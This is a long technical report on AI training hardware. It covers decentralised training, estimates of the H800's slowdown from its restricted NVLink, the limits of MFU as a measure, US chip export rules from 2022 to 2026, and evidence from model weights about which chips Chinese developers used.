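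Pipeline parallelism can divide one copy of a model between sites. Each participant then needs memory for only some of the layers, but the activations have to cross the internet at every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes how the company Pluralis Research trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way. Pluralis restricted the activations so that they took up to 100 times less data to send.

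Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute because much of the work is generating answers, and the machines that generate them can use weights from a few steps earlier. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect combined answers from more than 800 machines.

### How large these runs could become

Adding groups brings more computing power but makes each unit of computation less useful. The combined formula that Charles and colleagues fitted for N parameters and M groups says that loss is proportional to

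N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

To cancel the effect of M groups, the model has to be M^0.118 times as large. If the training data grows with the model, compute grows by the square of that factor, M^0.236. Eight groups then need about 1.6 times as much compute as one, and 10,000 groups need about nine times as much. Epoch AI makes a similar extrapolation and gets factors of 1.5 and 6.

These estimates for 10,000 groups are very uncertain, because Charles and colleagues tested at most eight. The formula also leaves out their finding that the penalty shrinks as models grow, so it may be too pessimistic. But when Douillard, Feng and colleagues went from 16 to 64 groups, with each group training for the same number of steps, total compute quadrupled and perplexity did not improve.

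In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet-based training runs had used about a thousandth as much compute as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, also trained over the internet and finished later, used about 5 × 10²³ operations, still about a thousandth of Grok 4's total and an eighth of DeepSeek-V3's.

Epoch AI expects the supply of accelerators to limit these runs before bandwidth does. It estimates that stronger compression would let a run like INTELLECT-1 train a model eight times as large, and that overlapping communication with computation could double the size again. Training compute grows with the square of model size, so the two methods together would allow about 250 times as much compute. That is about a thirtieth of the compute used to train Grok 4, and Epoch AI notes that developers have not tested many of these methods together or at scale.

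To estimate how much hardware participants might contribute, Epoch AI looks at two earlier networks. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power at its peak for a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. The money invested in Bitcoin's network would pay for a data centre capable of a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI concludes that today's decentralised networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, but probably won't catch up with frontier training this decade.

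Both comparisons may be too optimistic. Folding@home could use ordinary home computers, while Covenant-72B required at least eight B200s per participant. Bitcoin's specialised chips cannot train AI models, so its network shows how much money people might invest, not how much usable hardware exists.

Large companies can instead pay for fast links over long distances. In its study of power supply, Epoch AI describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across 23 US sites, joined by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. The sites would train a 72-trillion-parameter model with ordinary data parallelism and exchange gradients in about 0.22 seconds after each 4.8-second step. This would require links of 6 million Gb/s between neighbouring sites. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. It still expects companies to prefer single large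 sites where they can get enough power, because a network of sites needs more permits, has more points of failure and is harder to operate.

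## Measuring what a restricted chip costs in training

An H800 has the same memory and arithmetic speed as an H100, but its NVLink sends 200 GB/s instead of 450. How much this slows training depends on whether developers run the same program on both chips or adapt it to each.

### Three different penalties

It helps to separate three quantities:

- The unchanged-program slowdown is the extra time H800s need to run a program written for H100s, with the same model, batch and layout.
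- The redesigned slowdown is the extra time H800s need to reach the same model quality when developers have adapted both the model and the software to each chip. The H100 program also has to be the best available, because much of what DeepSeek did for its H800s would speed up H100s too.
- The total extra cost is measured in money. It includes chip prices, engineers' time, delays and any quality lost because the chip ruled out a better model.

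If a team rewrote its software until H800s trained as fast as H100s, the slowdown after the redesign would be zero, even though the team had paid for the rewrite.

### Estimating the unchanged-program slowdown

Tensor parallelism uses NVLink more heavily than other ways of splitting a model, so programs that rely on it should lose the most on an H800. The estimate below is calculated from published chip speeds, not measured. It covers one dense layer split across the eight accelerators of a server. The batch has b sequences of s tokens, and each token is a vector of h numbers.

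1. The layer has about 12h² weights, 4h² in attention and 8h² in the feed-forward part. Training takes six operations per weight for each token, so the layer needs 72bsh² operations, or 9bsh² per accelerator.
2. *MegaScale-MoE* gives the traffic per accelerator as 2bsh(n − 1)/n numbers for attention and the same again for the feed-forward part, where n is the number of accelerators. With n = 8, that makes 3.5bsh numbers in the forward pass and as many in the backward pass. At two bytes each, the total is 14bsh bytes.
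3. If the processors run at half their BF16 peak and no transfer overlaps with computation, the time per token is

9h² ÷ 494.5 trillion + 14h ÷ link bandwidth

| Vector length | Arithmetic (microseconds) | Transfer on H100 | Transfer on H800 | Extra time on H800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384, as in Llama 3.1 405B | 4.89 | 0.51 | 1.15 | 12% |
| 7,168, as in DeepSeek-V3 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 24% |

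Models with shorter vectors lose more, because arithmetic grows with the square of the vector length while traffic grows only in proportion to it. The result also depends on the other assumptions:

| Assumption | Extra time, length 16,384 | Extra time, length 7,168 |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 12% | 24% |
| Links reach 80% of their stated speed | 14% | 29% |
| Processors reach 80% of their BF16 peak | 18% | 35% |
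| Arithmetic in FP8 at half its peak, exchanges still in BF16 | 22% | 40% |
| Exchanges fully hidden behind computation | 0% | 0% |

The slow link causes a greater slowdown when arithmetic is faster. A whole training run would slow down by a smaller percentage than a single layer, because it also includes steps and delays that take equally long on both chips, such as traffic between servers, the optimiser and idle time in the pipeline.

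The last row is hard to achieve in practice. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (2026) found in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* that overlapping data transfers with computation can slow the computation by more than the transfer time it hides, because the two compete for the same chip.

ByteDance's measurements provide a rough check on the estimate. Communication took 32% of the training time for one of its internal MoE models on Hopper GPUs. If those GPUs were H800s, and all of that time was spent on NVLink transfers that did not overlap with computation, the H100's faster links would reduce communication to 14% of the original training time. Training on the H800 would then take about 22% longer than on the H100, which is within the estimated range.

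The same calculation gives a much smaller slowdown for the H800's predecessor, the A800. Nvidia made the A800 by cutting the A100's NVLink speed from 600 to 400 GB/s, counting both directions, according to Tom's Hardware. An A800 would take 2% longer than an A100 at a vector length of 16,384 and 5% longer at 7,168. The A800 and the H800 have the same link speed, but the H800 calculates about three times as fast, so it spends a larger share of its time waiting for data.

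### Estimates from 2023 and the missing benchmark

Reuters reported in May 2023 that industry experts expected the H800 to take 10–30% longer on some AI tasks and said it could double some costs (carried by Taipei Times, 2023). The calculation above falls mostly within the 10–30% range, but this only weakly supports either estimate because the experts' figure covers unspecified tasks.

NVLink transfers take 2.25 times as long on an H800 as on an H100. Slower links alone would therefore double the running time only in the extreme case where these transfers took up 80% of the time on an H100.

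Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, predicted at the time that the gap would "grow quickly over time" as training requirements rose, according to Asia Financial. By the estimate above, the gap did grow from the A800 to the H800, because arithmetic became faster while the restricted link stayed the same. Larger models do not necessarily widen it, since longer vectors require more arithmetic for each byte sent.

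Chinese buyers were also comparing the H800 with the chips they already had. Tencent estimated that H800 systems would cut the training time of its largest model from 11 days to four, according to Asia Financial. An H800 can therefore be a large improvement for its buyer even if it is slower than an H100.

No public test appears to run the same training program on both H800s and H100s, or on both A800s and A100s. ByteDance trained the MoE model Mixtral 8x7B on 32 H800s, 32 A100s and 32 H20s, but not on H100s.

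*Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024) compares training on A100s and H100s. The H100 has more than triple the A100's arithmetic speed, but only about 50% more NVLink and memory bandwidth. With the best layout for each chip, MFU fell from 59.67% on A100s to 40.77% on H100s, which the paper attributes to transfers that no longer fully overlap with computation. Moving from an H100 to an H800 raises the ratio of arithmetic speed to NVLink bandwidth by a similar factor, but the drop in MFU should be smaller because the H800 keeps the H100's memory bandwidth and network cards.

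### DeepSeek-V3 beside training runs on H100s

The slowdown after redesign is harder to estimate, because no developer has published its best H800 program alongside an equally well-tuned H100 one. A common substitute is comparing the MFU of separate training runs. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) gives an MFU of 38–43% for Llama 3.1. The percentages below for Nvidia's two runs are its reported speeds divided by the H100's BF16 peak.

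| Training run | Accelerators | Number format | MFU, relative to the BF16 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, by DeepSeek | 2,048 H800s | Mostly FP8 | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, by Nvidia | 1,024 H100s | Mostly FP8 | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, by Meta | 8,192–16,384 H100s† | BF16† | 38–43% |
| Qwen3-235B, by Nvidia | 256 H100s | BF16 | 32.4% |
| 352-billion-parameter MoE, by ByteDance | 240–1,440 H800s | – | 27.9–32.5% |

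† A commonly reported figure.

The first two rows are the most comparable because they use the same model and sequence length and similar FP8 methods. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports 1,412 tokens per second for each H100. DeepSeek's H800s each processed about 1,540, or 9% more, despite their slower NVLink.

The 9% difference shows only that good software on an H800 can outweigh the H100's faster links, not that H800s are faster for training V3. DeepSeek built its software around this one model and used DualPipe to overlap communication with computation, while Nvidia adapted a general training program. Nvidia also split the attention matrices between pairs of GPUs, which DeepSeek avoided. Nvidia's test had one advantage over DeepSeek's real training run, because Nvidia forced the router to spread tokens evenly.

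Software differences on the same chip can be larger still. With 1,440 H800s, ByteDance's 352-billion-parameter model would take 15.5 days to train on one trillion tokens using Megatron-LM, but 8.2 days using ByteDance's own system. The slower NVLink accounts for a much smaller difference in the estimates above, so its effect can be easy to miss when comparing runs by different teams.

With training redesigned around the restricted chip, the remaining slowdown for DeepSeek-V3 is probably small, because the network cards, not NVLink, limited the speed of its expert exchanges. Faster NVLink might still have made other layouts or models more attractive, and the total extra cost of training includes the loss of those options.

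### Why MFU is a poor measure of the penalty

The biggest problem with the table is that all the percentages are relative to the BF16 peak, even though V3 ran mostly in FP8, while Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 ran in BF16. Tao and colleagues also divide by the BF16 peak for their 8-bit runs. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) does the same for FP4 and explains that the result measures effective training speed, not how busy the 4-bit hardware is.

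Nvidia's tests allow a rough correction for FP8. On GB200s, V3's training ran 22% faster in FP8 than in BF16. If FP8 gave H800s the same gain, DeepSeek would have reached an MFU of about 32% in BF16, almost exactly what Nvidia measured for Qwen3-235B on H100s. This assumes that both chip generations benefit equally from FP8, so the close match may be a coincidence.

Developers also count the useful arithmetic differently, which is why V3 has a second, higher MFU figure of 43.7%. That figure counts attention as if every token attended to the whole sequence. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* uses the same method for an 8-billion-parameter model with sequences of 8,192 tokens. Attention then makes up 12.9 of the 57.9 billion operations per token, so counting only attention to earlier tokens would lower the MFU by about 11% without any change in speed. *Beam Model Technical Report*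 (2026) leaves these attention operations out, which makes a difference of only about 2% in its case.

An MoE model can have a lower MFU than a dense model on the same chip, even if the chip's links are fast enough, which makes the two harder to compare. Nvidia's engineers found that matrix multiplication took about 70% of the running time in Llama 3 405B, a dense model, but less than 50% in V3, an MoE model. The rest of V3's time includes work such as choosing experts and rearranging tokens, which adds almost nothing to the useful arithmetic.

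The MoE model may still be the better use of the hardware. Tao and colleagues write the cost of training as

GPU-hours = useful operations needed to reach a given quality ÷ useful operations per GPU-hour

Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) measures how much of the hardware's peak compute training uses, but not how many operations the model needs. A model that needs half as many operations as a dense model can run at two-thirds of the dense model's MFU and still take a quarter fewer GPU-hours. A developer who changes a model to suit a slow link could raise its MFU while also increasing the operations needed, and the change would look like an improvement if judged by MFU alone.

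Cluster size also affects MFU. ByteDance's MFU fell from 32.5% on 240 H800s to 27.9% on 1,440 because the total batch stayed the same. Each pipeline had fewer small batches, so its accelerators sat idle for more of the time. When ByteDance increased the batch in step with the number of accelerators, training speed rose almost in proportion. Llama 3.1's run used four to eight times as many accelerators as V3's, so part of any difference in MFU between them may come from cluster size.

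Some MFU figures also leave out interruptions. The Beam run on Nvidia's B300s had an MFU of 21% at its normal speed but 18% when its developers included the slow periods after restarts. Model size and software can also affect MFU. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports a median MFU of 19–21% for Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on H100s. The H100s had the full NVLink speed, but their MFU was about half that of V3 on H800s.

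A chip with a higher MFU does not necessarily train faster, because MFU is measured against the chip's own peak arithmetic speed. In ByteDance's tests on three kinds of chip, MFU fell as arithmetic speed rose, because memory and link speeds did not keep up. An H20's slower processor spends less time waiting for data, so it can reach a higher share of its peak. Huawei's 30% for Pangu Ultra MoE is likewise a share of the Ascend's own peak.

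### Ant Group's cost per trillion tokens

Ant Group compared chips by price as well as speed. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes Ling-Plus, an MoE model with 290 billion total and 28.8 billion active parameters. Ant trained it on 9 trillion tokens with five types of accelerator, identified only as A to E, from most to least available.

The first five columns below are Ant's figures. The last two are calculated from them, using six operations per active parameter for each token.

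| Type | Peak speed (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Supports FP8 | Cost per hour (RMB) | Cost of one hour at 1,000 TFLOP/s of peak speed (RMB) | Share of peak needed to train on 1 trillion tokens for 5.08 million RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 64 | No | 7 | 18.9 | 18% |
| B | 120 | 96 | No | 4.5 | 37.5 | 35% |
| C | 312 | 80 | No | 10 | 32.1 | 30% |
| D | 989 | 80 | Yes | 27.5 | 27.8 | 26% |
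| E | 147 | 96 | Yes | 5.64 | 38.4 | 36% |

Type D's specifications match those of the H100 and H800, type C's match those of the A100 and A800, and type E's are close to those of the H20. Types A and B do not match any common Nvidia chip.

Ant estimates that training Ling-Plus on one trillion tokens costs 6.35 million RMB on type D chips and 5.08 million RMB, or 20% less, on a "lower-specification hardware system". It doesn't say which chips that system contains or give separate costs for types A, B, C and E.

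Type D also did not run very efficiently. At 27.5 RMB per hour, 6.35 million RMB pays for about 231,000 chip-hours, which implies an MFU of 21%. At an MFU of 26%, type D would have cost the same as the cheaper system. DeepSeek needed 180,000 H800-hours per trillion tokens to train V3, which would cost 4.95 million RMB at Ant's price for type D. That is less than Ant's cheaper option, even though V3 has more active parameters.

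Ant's result shows that slower chips can be a good buy, but not that they cost less than a fast chip running the best possible program. The saving also depends on prices. Per unit of peak arithmetic speed, only type A is cheaper than type D, so a system of the other types would need a higher MFU than one of type D to save money. Ant also had reason to use slower chips because the fastest ones were scarce and it needed them for its AI services at busy times.

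The figures appear to cover only the hardware, not the large amount of engineering needed to use five types of chip. Some platforms lacked basic operations for MoE training or ran them differently, and small numerical differences could accumulate into large ones over a long run. Ant built tools to move jobs between clusters, find faults and copy data. It also used the EDiT training method, which resembles DiLoCo but lets faster groups do more steps before each exchange instead of waiting for slower ones. Ant reports a maximum speed-up of 66.1% from EDiT.

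The same trade-off applies to the H800. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed, a slowdown of 12–24% on a run the size of V3's would cost roughly $0.7–1.3 million. A team of experienced engineers could cost more than that, but its software would speed up later runs too. For a run 100 times as large, the same slowdown would cost $70–130 million, and rewriting the software would be much easier to justify.

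### An experiment that would isolate the penalty

Zhao and colleagues compared two network layouts on DeepSeek's cluster and found that V3's training speed differed by only 0.1%. A test this precise could easily detect a slowdown of a few percent caused by slower links.

To measure the penalty, researchers would need two programs and two clusters that differ only in their accelerators, with the same servers, network cards, power limits and training data. They would then measure four training times:

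| | H100 cluster | H800 cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Program tuned for H100s | t₁ | t₂ |
| Program tuned for H800s | t₃ | t₄ |

The unchanged-program slowdown is

t₂ ÷ t₁ − 1

and the redesigned slowdown is

(shorter of t₂ and t₄) ÷ (shorter of t₁ and t₃) − 1

The third measurement, t₃, shows how much of a redesign's benefit would also occur on H100s. Without it, researchers could mistake a general software improvement for a successful adaptation to the H800.

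The first part would take little compute. If both clusters train the same model in the same way, it should learn equally well on both, so the researchers would only have to compare speeds over a short period. One hundred of V3's training steps take about 33 minutes on 2,048 accelerators, or about 1,100 chip-hours. The router would have to assign tokens to experts as it does in real training, because forcing an even spread would hide delays on overloaded links.

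A redesign that changes the model needs a longer test. The researchers would have to train each version to the same loss and compare the chip-hours used, probably with smaller models to keep the cost down. They would also have to put equal effort into tuning for each chip and record the engineers' hours, which count toward the total extra cost.

The test might be possible without any H800s. An H100 has 18 NVLink connections, each carrying 25 GB/s per direction, so eight of them provide the H800's 200 GB/s. If an operator could switch off the other ten, the same accelerators could be tested at both bandwidths, which would also rule out differences between individual chips.

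## What US rules limit and which chips Chinese developers used

Nvidia cut the H800's NVLink speed to comply with a US rule that lasted about a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports, has since repeatedly changed which resource it limits.

| Date | Resource limited | Threshold | Chips that fitted beneath it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Links and arithmetic, if a chip reached both limits | 600 GB/s two-way, and an arithmetic score of 4,800 | A800, H800 |
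| October 2023 | Arithmetic, in total and per unit of chip area | TPP of 4,800, or TPP of 1,600 with a performance density of 5.92 | H20 |
| December 2024 | Bandwidth of HBM sold separately | 2 GB/s per square millimetre† | No HBM then in production† |
| April 2025 | Memory and link bandwidth | The H20's own bandwidths | RTX Pro 6000D† |
| January 2026 | Arithmetic and memory bandwidth | TPP of 21,000 and 6,500 GB/s | H200, AMD's MI325X (with a licence) |

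† A commonly reported figure or example, not one quoted from an official text.

### From links to arithmetic and memory

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip reached two limits at once. One was an arithmetic score:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

A chip reaches the 4,800 limit at 300 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers or 600 TFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. The other limit was 600 GB/s of link bandwidth, counting both directions and every connection except those to memory. A chip with slower links could therefore have any arithmetic speed and any memory bandwidth. The H800 has 528 GB/s of link bandwidth, 400 from NVLink and 128 from its connection to the server's CPUs, while the H100 has 1,028 GB/s.

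A year later the bureau dropped the link test. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, officials believed that chips designed to pass it could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) kept the arithmetic score almost unchanged, under the name total processing performance (TPP), and added a second measure:

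performance density = TPP ÷ area of the processor dies in square millimetres

A data-centre chip needs a full licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. CSET explains that a TPP limit of 1,600 alone would also have caught discontinued data-centre chips and gaming chips. For somewhat weaker data-centre chips, exporters only have to notify the bureau before shipping to China, and the bureau can object. These chips have a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

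The next table applies these definitions to the chips' published speeds and commonly reported die sizes.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Links, two-way (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,990 | 6.0 | 664 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 1,028 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 528 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 2.9 | 1,028 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 1,028 | 4,800 |
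| GB200, per GPU | 40,000 | about 25 | over 1,800 | 8,000 |

The A100 is just above the limits for arithmetic, links and density, so the bureau probably set them with that chip in mind. The H20 is just below the notification limits, with a TPP of 2,370 (the limit is 2,400) and a density of 2.9 (the limit is 3.2), so Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence or a notification. The H20 reportedly has the H100's large die with most of the arithmetic units disabled. A die half that size with the same TPP would have had a density of about 5.8, and exporters would have had to notify the bureau.

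The December 2024 rule was the first to limit memory. It covered HBM sold as separate stacks, which Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei need for their own accelerators, but not HBM already packaged with a processor, so the H20 remained legal to sell.

In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 to China. Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a stock-market filing that the requirement also covered any other chip matching the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The rules now limited interconnect bandwidth again, and a chip's own memory bandwidth for the first time. Nvidia's quarterly results (2025) include $4.6 billion of H20 sales and a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

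The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then loosened the policy for chips far more powerful than the H20. The bureau had normally refused licences for China, but since 15 January 2026 it has considered applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The rule lists the H200 and the MI325X as examples. The MI325X is just under the TPP limit, at about 20,900.

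Exporters still need a licence and have to meet several conditions:

- A US laboratory must test samples from every shipment.
- Sales to China must not delay orders from US customers.
- The total TPP of a product's exports to China must not exceed half the total shipped to US customers.

Applicants must also declare the chip's link bandwidth and memory capacity, but the rule doesn't cap either. An H200 with full-speed NVLink can therefore qualify, while a GB200 exceeds both of the limits the rule does set.

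### The H20 in decode and in training

The H20 has far less arithmetic speed than the H100, but its memory is slightly larger and faster. Somala's *Ban the H20* reports that the H20 generates up to 20% more tokens per second than an H100 and takes 25% less time between tokens with small batches, but doesn't name the model or software used.

The first figure matches the roofline estimate given earlier. But the H20's 19% higher memory bandwidth alone would reduce the time between tokens by only 16%. Its larger memory could explain the rest of the reduction if it allowed the model to run on fewer chips, with fewer exchanges between them.

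The H20's lead depends on how many tokens share each read of the weights. For B tokens in BF16, the time per weight is

max(2B ÷ peak speed, 2 ÷ memory bandwidth)

The H20 is faster than the H100 for batches of up to about 44 tokens. At 100 tokens, it runs at 44% of the H100's speed, and at about 295 or more, it runs at 15%. In an MoE model, these counts apply to each expert, so DeepSeek-V3's batch can grow to about 1,400 tokens before the H20 becomes slower in the expert layers.

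The H20's lead over the H100 also depends on the kind of attention. The lead holds with Llama 3.1 405B's grouped-query attention, but V3's latent attention needs much more arithmetic per byte, and the roofline implies that an H20 would take 5.5 times as long as an H100 to compute it. V3's attention is unlikely to be limited by memory on an H20 even in long conversations, because it does the same number of operations per byte at any length. Somala disagrees, arguing that long conversations stay limited by memory even with latent attention.

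A slow processor is a bigger handicap in training. DeepSeek's H800s did about 385 TFLOP/s of useful work on V3, more than the H20's FP8 peak of 296. H20s would have needed 1.3 times as many chip-hours even if they ran at their peak, and 2.6 times as many if they ran at half of it. Both ratios are much smaller than the sevenfold difference between the two chips' peak speeds, because the H800s ran far below their own peak.

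Training on H20s is therefore slow but possible. The April 2025 news story *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* quotes a group's claim that Tencent had installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model.

### Which chips trained V3

DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia could sell in China without a licence until the 2023 rule took effect. The group quoted in the news story claims the cluster was still "likely in breach" of a separate limit on supercomputers.

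The October 2022 rule defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 PFLOP/s of 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 PFLOP/s of 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet. An H800 does about 67 TFLOP/s of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the whole cluster does about 137 PFLOP/s, below the 32-bit threshold. The chips' matrix units are several times faster on 32-bit inputs but round them first, so the cluster might meet the definition if those units count.

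### Traces of Blackwell in published weights

The most detailed evidence on the 2026 models comes from Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published on 12 November 2026. It matches six models from four Chinese developers to Nvidia's Blackwell generation (including the B200 and GB200), and earlier models from the same developers to the older Hopper generation (including the H800 and H100).

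| Model | Released | Matching chips | Estimated number of chips | Developer's last Hopper match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 |
| MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | B200 or B300 | 500–600 | MiniMax-M2.7, April 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 |
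| Ling-3.1-flash (Ant Group) | October 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100–1,650 | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 |

The sixth model, Kimi K3.1-Pro, was initialized with the same random numbers as K3 and may be the same model with more post-training, so it adds little independent evidence.

The method relies on faint traces of a model's initial weights that remain after training. Before training begins, software fills the weight matrices with random numbers generated from a starting number called the seed. An accelerator generates these numbers in parallel, and in common training software their arrangement depends on how many processing units the chip has. The H800, H100 and H200 have 132, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. The same seed therefore produces a different arrangement on each group of chips.

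Unemployment Labs searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for random numbers that resemble the published weights. With so many attempts, some will match well by chance. For N independent attempts, the best chance match should be roughly

√(2 ln N)

standard deviations above the average, which is 7.7 for 6 trillion. Unemployment Labs puts it at about 8. Its strongest match for each of the six models is between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

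Very faint traces are enough for such a result because models have so many weights. Across a billion weights, unrelated random numbers typically show a correlation of about 0.00003, so a correlation of 0.0016 would be 50 times as large.

Unemployment Labs also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right about all of them. For V4-Flash and Kimi K3, the lab reproduced the match on actual Blackwell chips.

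The match is strong evidence of which chips created the initial weights, but weaker evidence of which chips trained the model. Creating the initial weights takes very little time, and a developer could then move them to other hardware. The estimated chip counts assume that this did not happen and that the chips ran at 35% of their peak, usually for two to three months. The full ranges are wide, such as 250 to 4,500 chips for V4-Flash. The same calculation for V3 gives 2,000–2,500 chips, which agrees with DeepSeek's figure of 2,048.

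Specially configured AMD chips could produce the same pattern. Unemployment Labs ruled them out for V4-Flash and considers them very unlikely for the other models. The method can't confirm DeepSeek's statement that it used H800s for older models, because H100s and H200s leave the same traces. It also can't show where the chips were, how a developer got access to them or whether anyone broke the law.

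Huawei says its own chips did part of V4-Flash's training. Both accounts could be true if DeepSeek started the model on Blackwells and did some of the later work on Ascends. The amount of computation doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used, because its 2,048 H800s could also have done the training in about five weeks at the speed they reached on V3. That estimate assumes six operations per active parameter for each of the 32 trillion training tokens, or about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations in total.

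If DeepSeek did train V4-Pro on GB200s or GB300s, that could help explain why it removed V3's rule that each token could go to at most four servers. NVLink can connect 72 of these accelerators in a rack, so a token can reach experts on many of them without going through slower network cards. This explanation fits V4-Flash less well, because B200 and B300 servers usually link only eight accelerators.

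Other Chinese developers appear not to have switched to Blackwell. The newest models that Unemployment Labs could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialised AI chips, and Unemployment Labs found no trace of Nvidia hardware in its weights.

Restricted Nvidia chips have also reached China itself, and Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that these chips draw more than 1.5 gigawatts in total. A GB200 rack draws about 1.9 kW per accelerator, so 1% of 1.5 gigawatts would run about 7,700, roughly as many as the five training runs in the table would need together.

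### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A Chinese company can also train a model on chips in another country. The 2023 rule required a licence to supply restricted chips to Chinese companies' own data centres abroad, but CSET pointed out at the time that these companies could still rent chips from foreign cloud providers.

A rule in force since 19 November 2026 covers such rentals. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, above which supplying restricted chips to a data centre that serves companies headquartered in China requires a licence.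 The limit applies to linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing the chips among connected sites.

The threshold equals about 300 GB200s or 760 H100s. All five estimated Blackwell runs exceed it, although the low end of the range for MiniMax-M3 is only 200 chips. Developers can still do smaller runs without a licence. If each H100 ran as fast as DeepSeek's H800s did, 760 of them could train V3 in about five months.

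Data centres that already provided more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January and could still change the rule. As of 4 December, Nanos and colleagues expected further legislation and named two bills, RASA and MATCH.

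## Whether adaptation weakens controls on links and memory

US rules have limited links, arithmetic and memory at different times, and Chinese developers have learned to use less of all three. Critics and supporters of the controls draw opposite conclusions from this.

### The positions

Some critics, including Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) in *Whack-a-Chip*, argue that better software can defeat any hardware limit. Their evidence is Hunyuan-Large, an MoE model that Tencent says it trained on H20s. They attribute this to the MoE design, 16-bit arithmetic, direct transfers between GPUs, and software that divides the weights, gradients and optimiser state among many chips. They expect Nvidia to design a chip just below the limit each time the US lowers it, and Chinese developers to use that chip effectively. They suggest that the US government instead train models on restricted hardware itself,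 to learn what foreign developers can do.

Other critics say the controls build up a competitor. They argue that tighter controls would speed up China's move to its own chips and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American ones. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) attributes this view to Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang and others.

Supporters of the controls answer that efficiency gains let a developer do more with whatever hardware it has. According to *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary from the US research institute RAND, a more efficient method lets one developer match an existing model with fewer chips, but it also lets another build a stronger model with the chips it already has. Amodei writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that companies spend such savings on training better models. He expects the most capable systems to need millions of chips, so he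 doesn't see a good model trained on a few thousand as a failure of the controls. Both sides have commercial interests, since Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, and Nvidia profits from sales to China.

In AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), Grunewald and Akula call for tighter controls on memory. They point out that three companies, two South Korean and one American, make 97% of HBM, which accounts for half the cost of producing an AI chip. The Chinese memory maker CXMT is developing HBM that is three to four years behind what those companies make. Grunewald and Akula would restrict the tools for bonding memory layers together, press the Netherlands to stop servicing chipmaking machines in China, and require US suppliers to get a licence before dealing with CXMT. The RAND commentary also asked for limits on memory bandwidth in finished chips such as the H20, because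 reasoning models need so much computation to answer users.

### What can replace each resource

The table sets out what developers have used in place of each resource, with figures from the cases described earlier.

| Resource | Substitutes | Size of the effect | What they don't replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links, in training | Fewer copies of each token, FP8, overlap | V3's expert traffic between servers fell by almost two-thirds, and most of the rest overlapped with computation | Fast links within a group that shares one copy of the model |
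| Links, in decode | Overlap, multi-token prediction | V3's maximum over network cards rises from 67 to about 120 tokens per second per user | The GB200 rack's maximum, which is 18 times as high and rises too |
| Memory capacity | Recomputation, compressed caches, FP4 | Less than 5% more computation saved 42 GB per GPU in training V3. The cache per token is 79 times smaller in V4.1-Flash than in V3 | Room for the weights |
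| Memory bandwidth | Larger batches, sparse attention, FP4 | FP4 halves the bytes per FP8 weight, and large batches share each read among many users | Speed for a single user |
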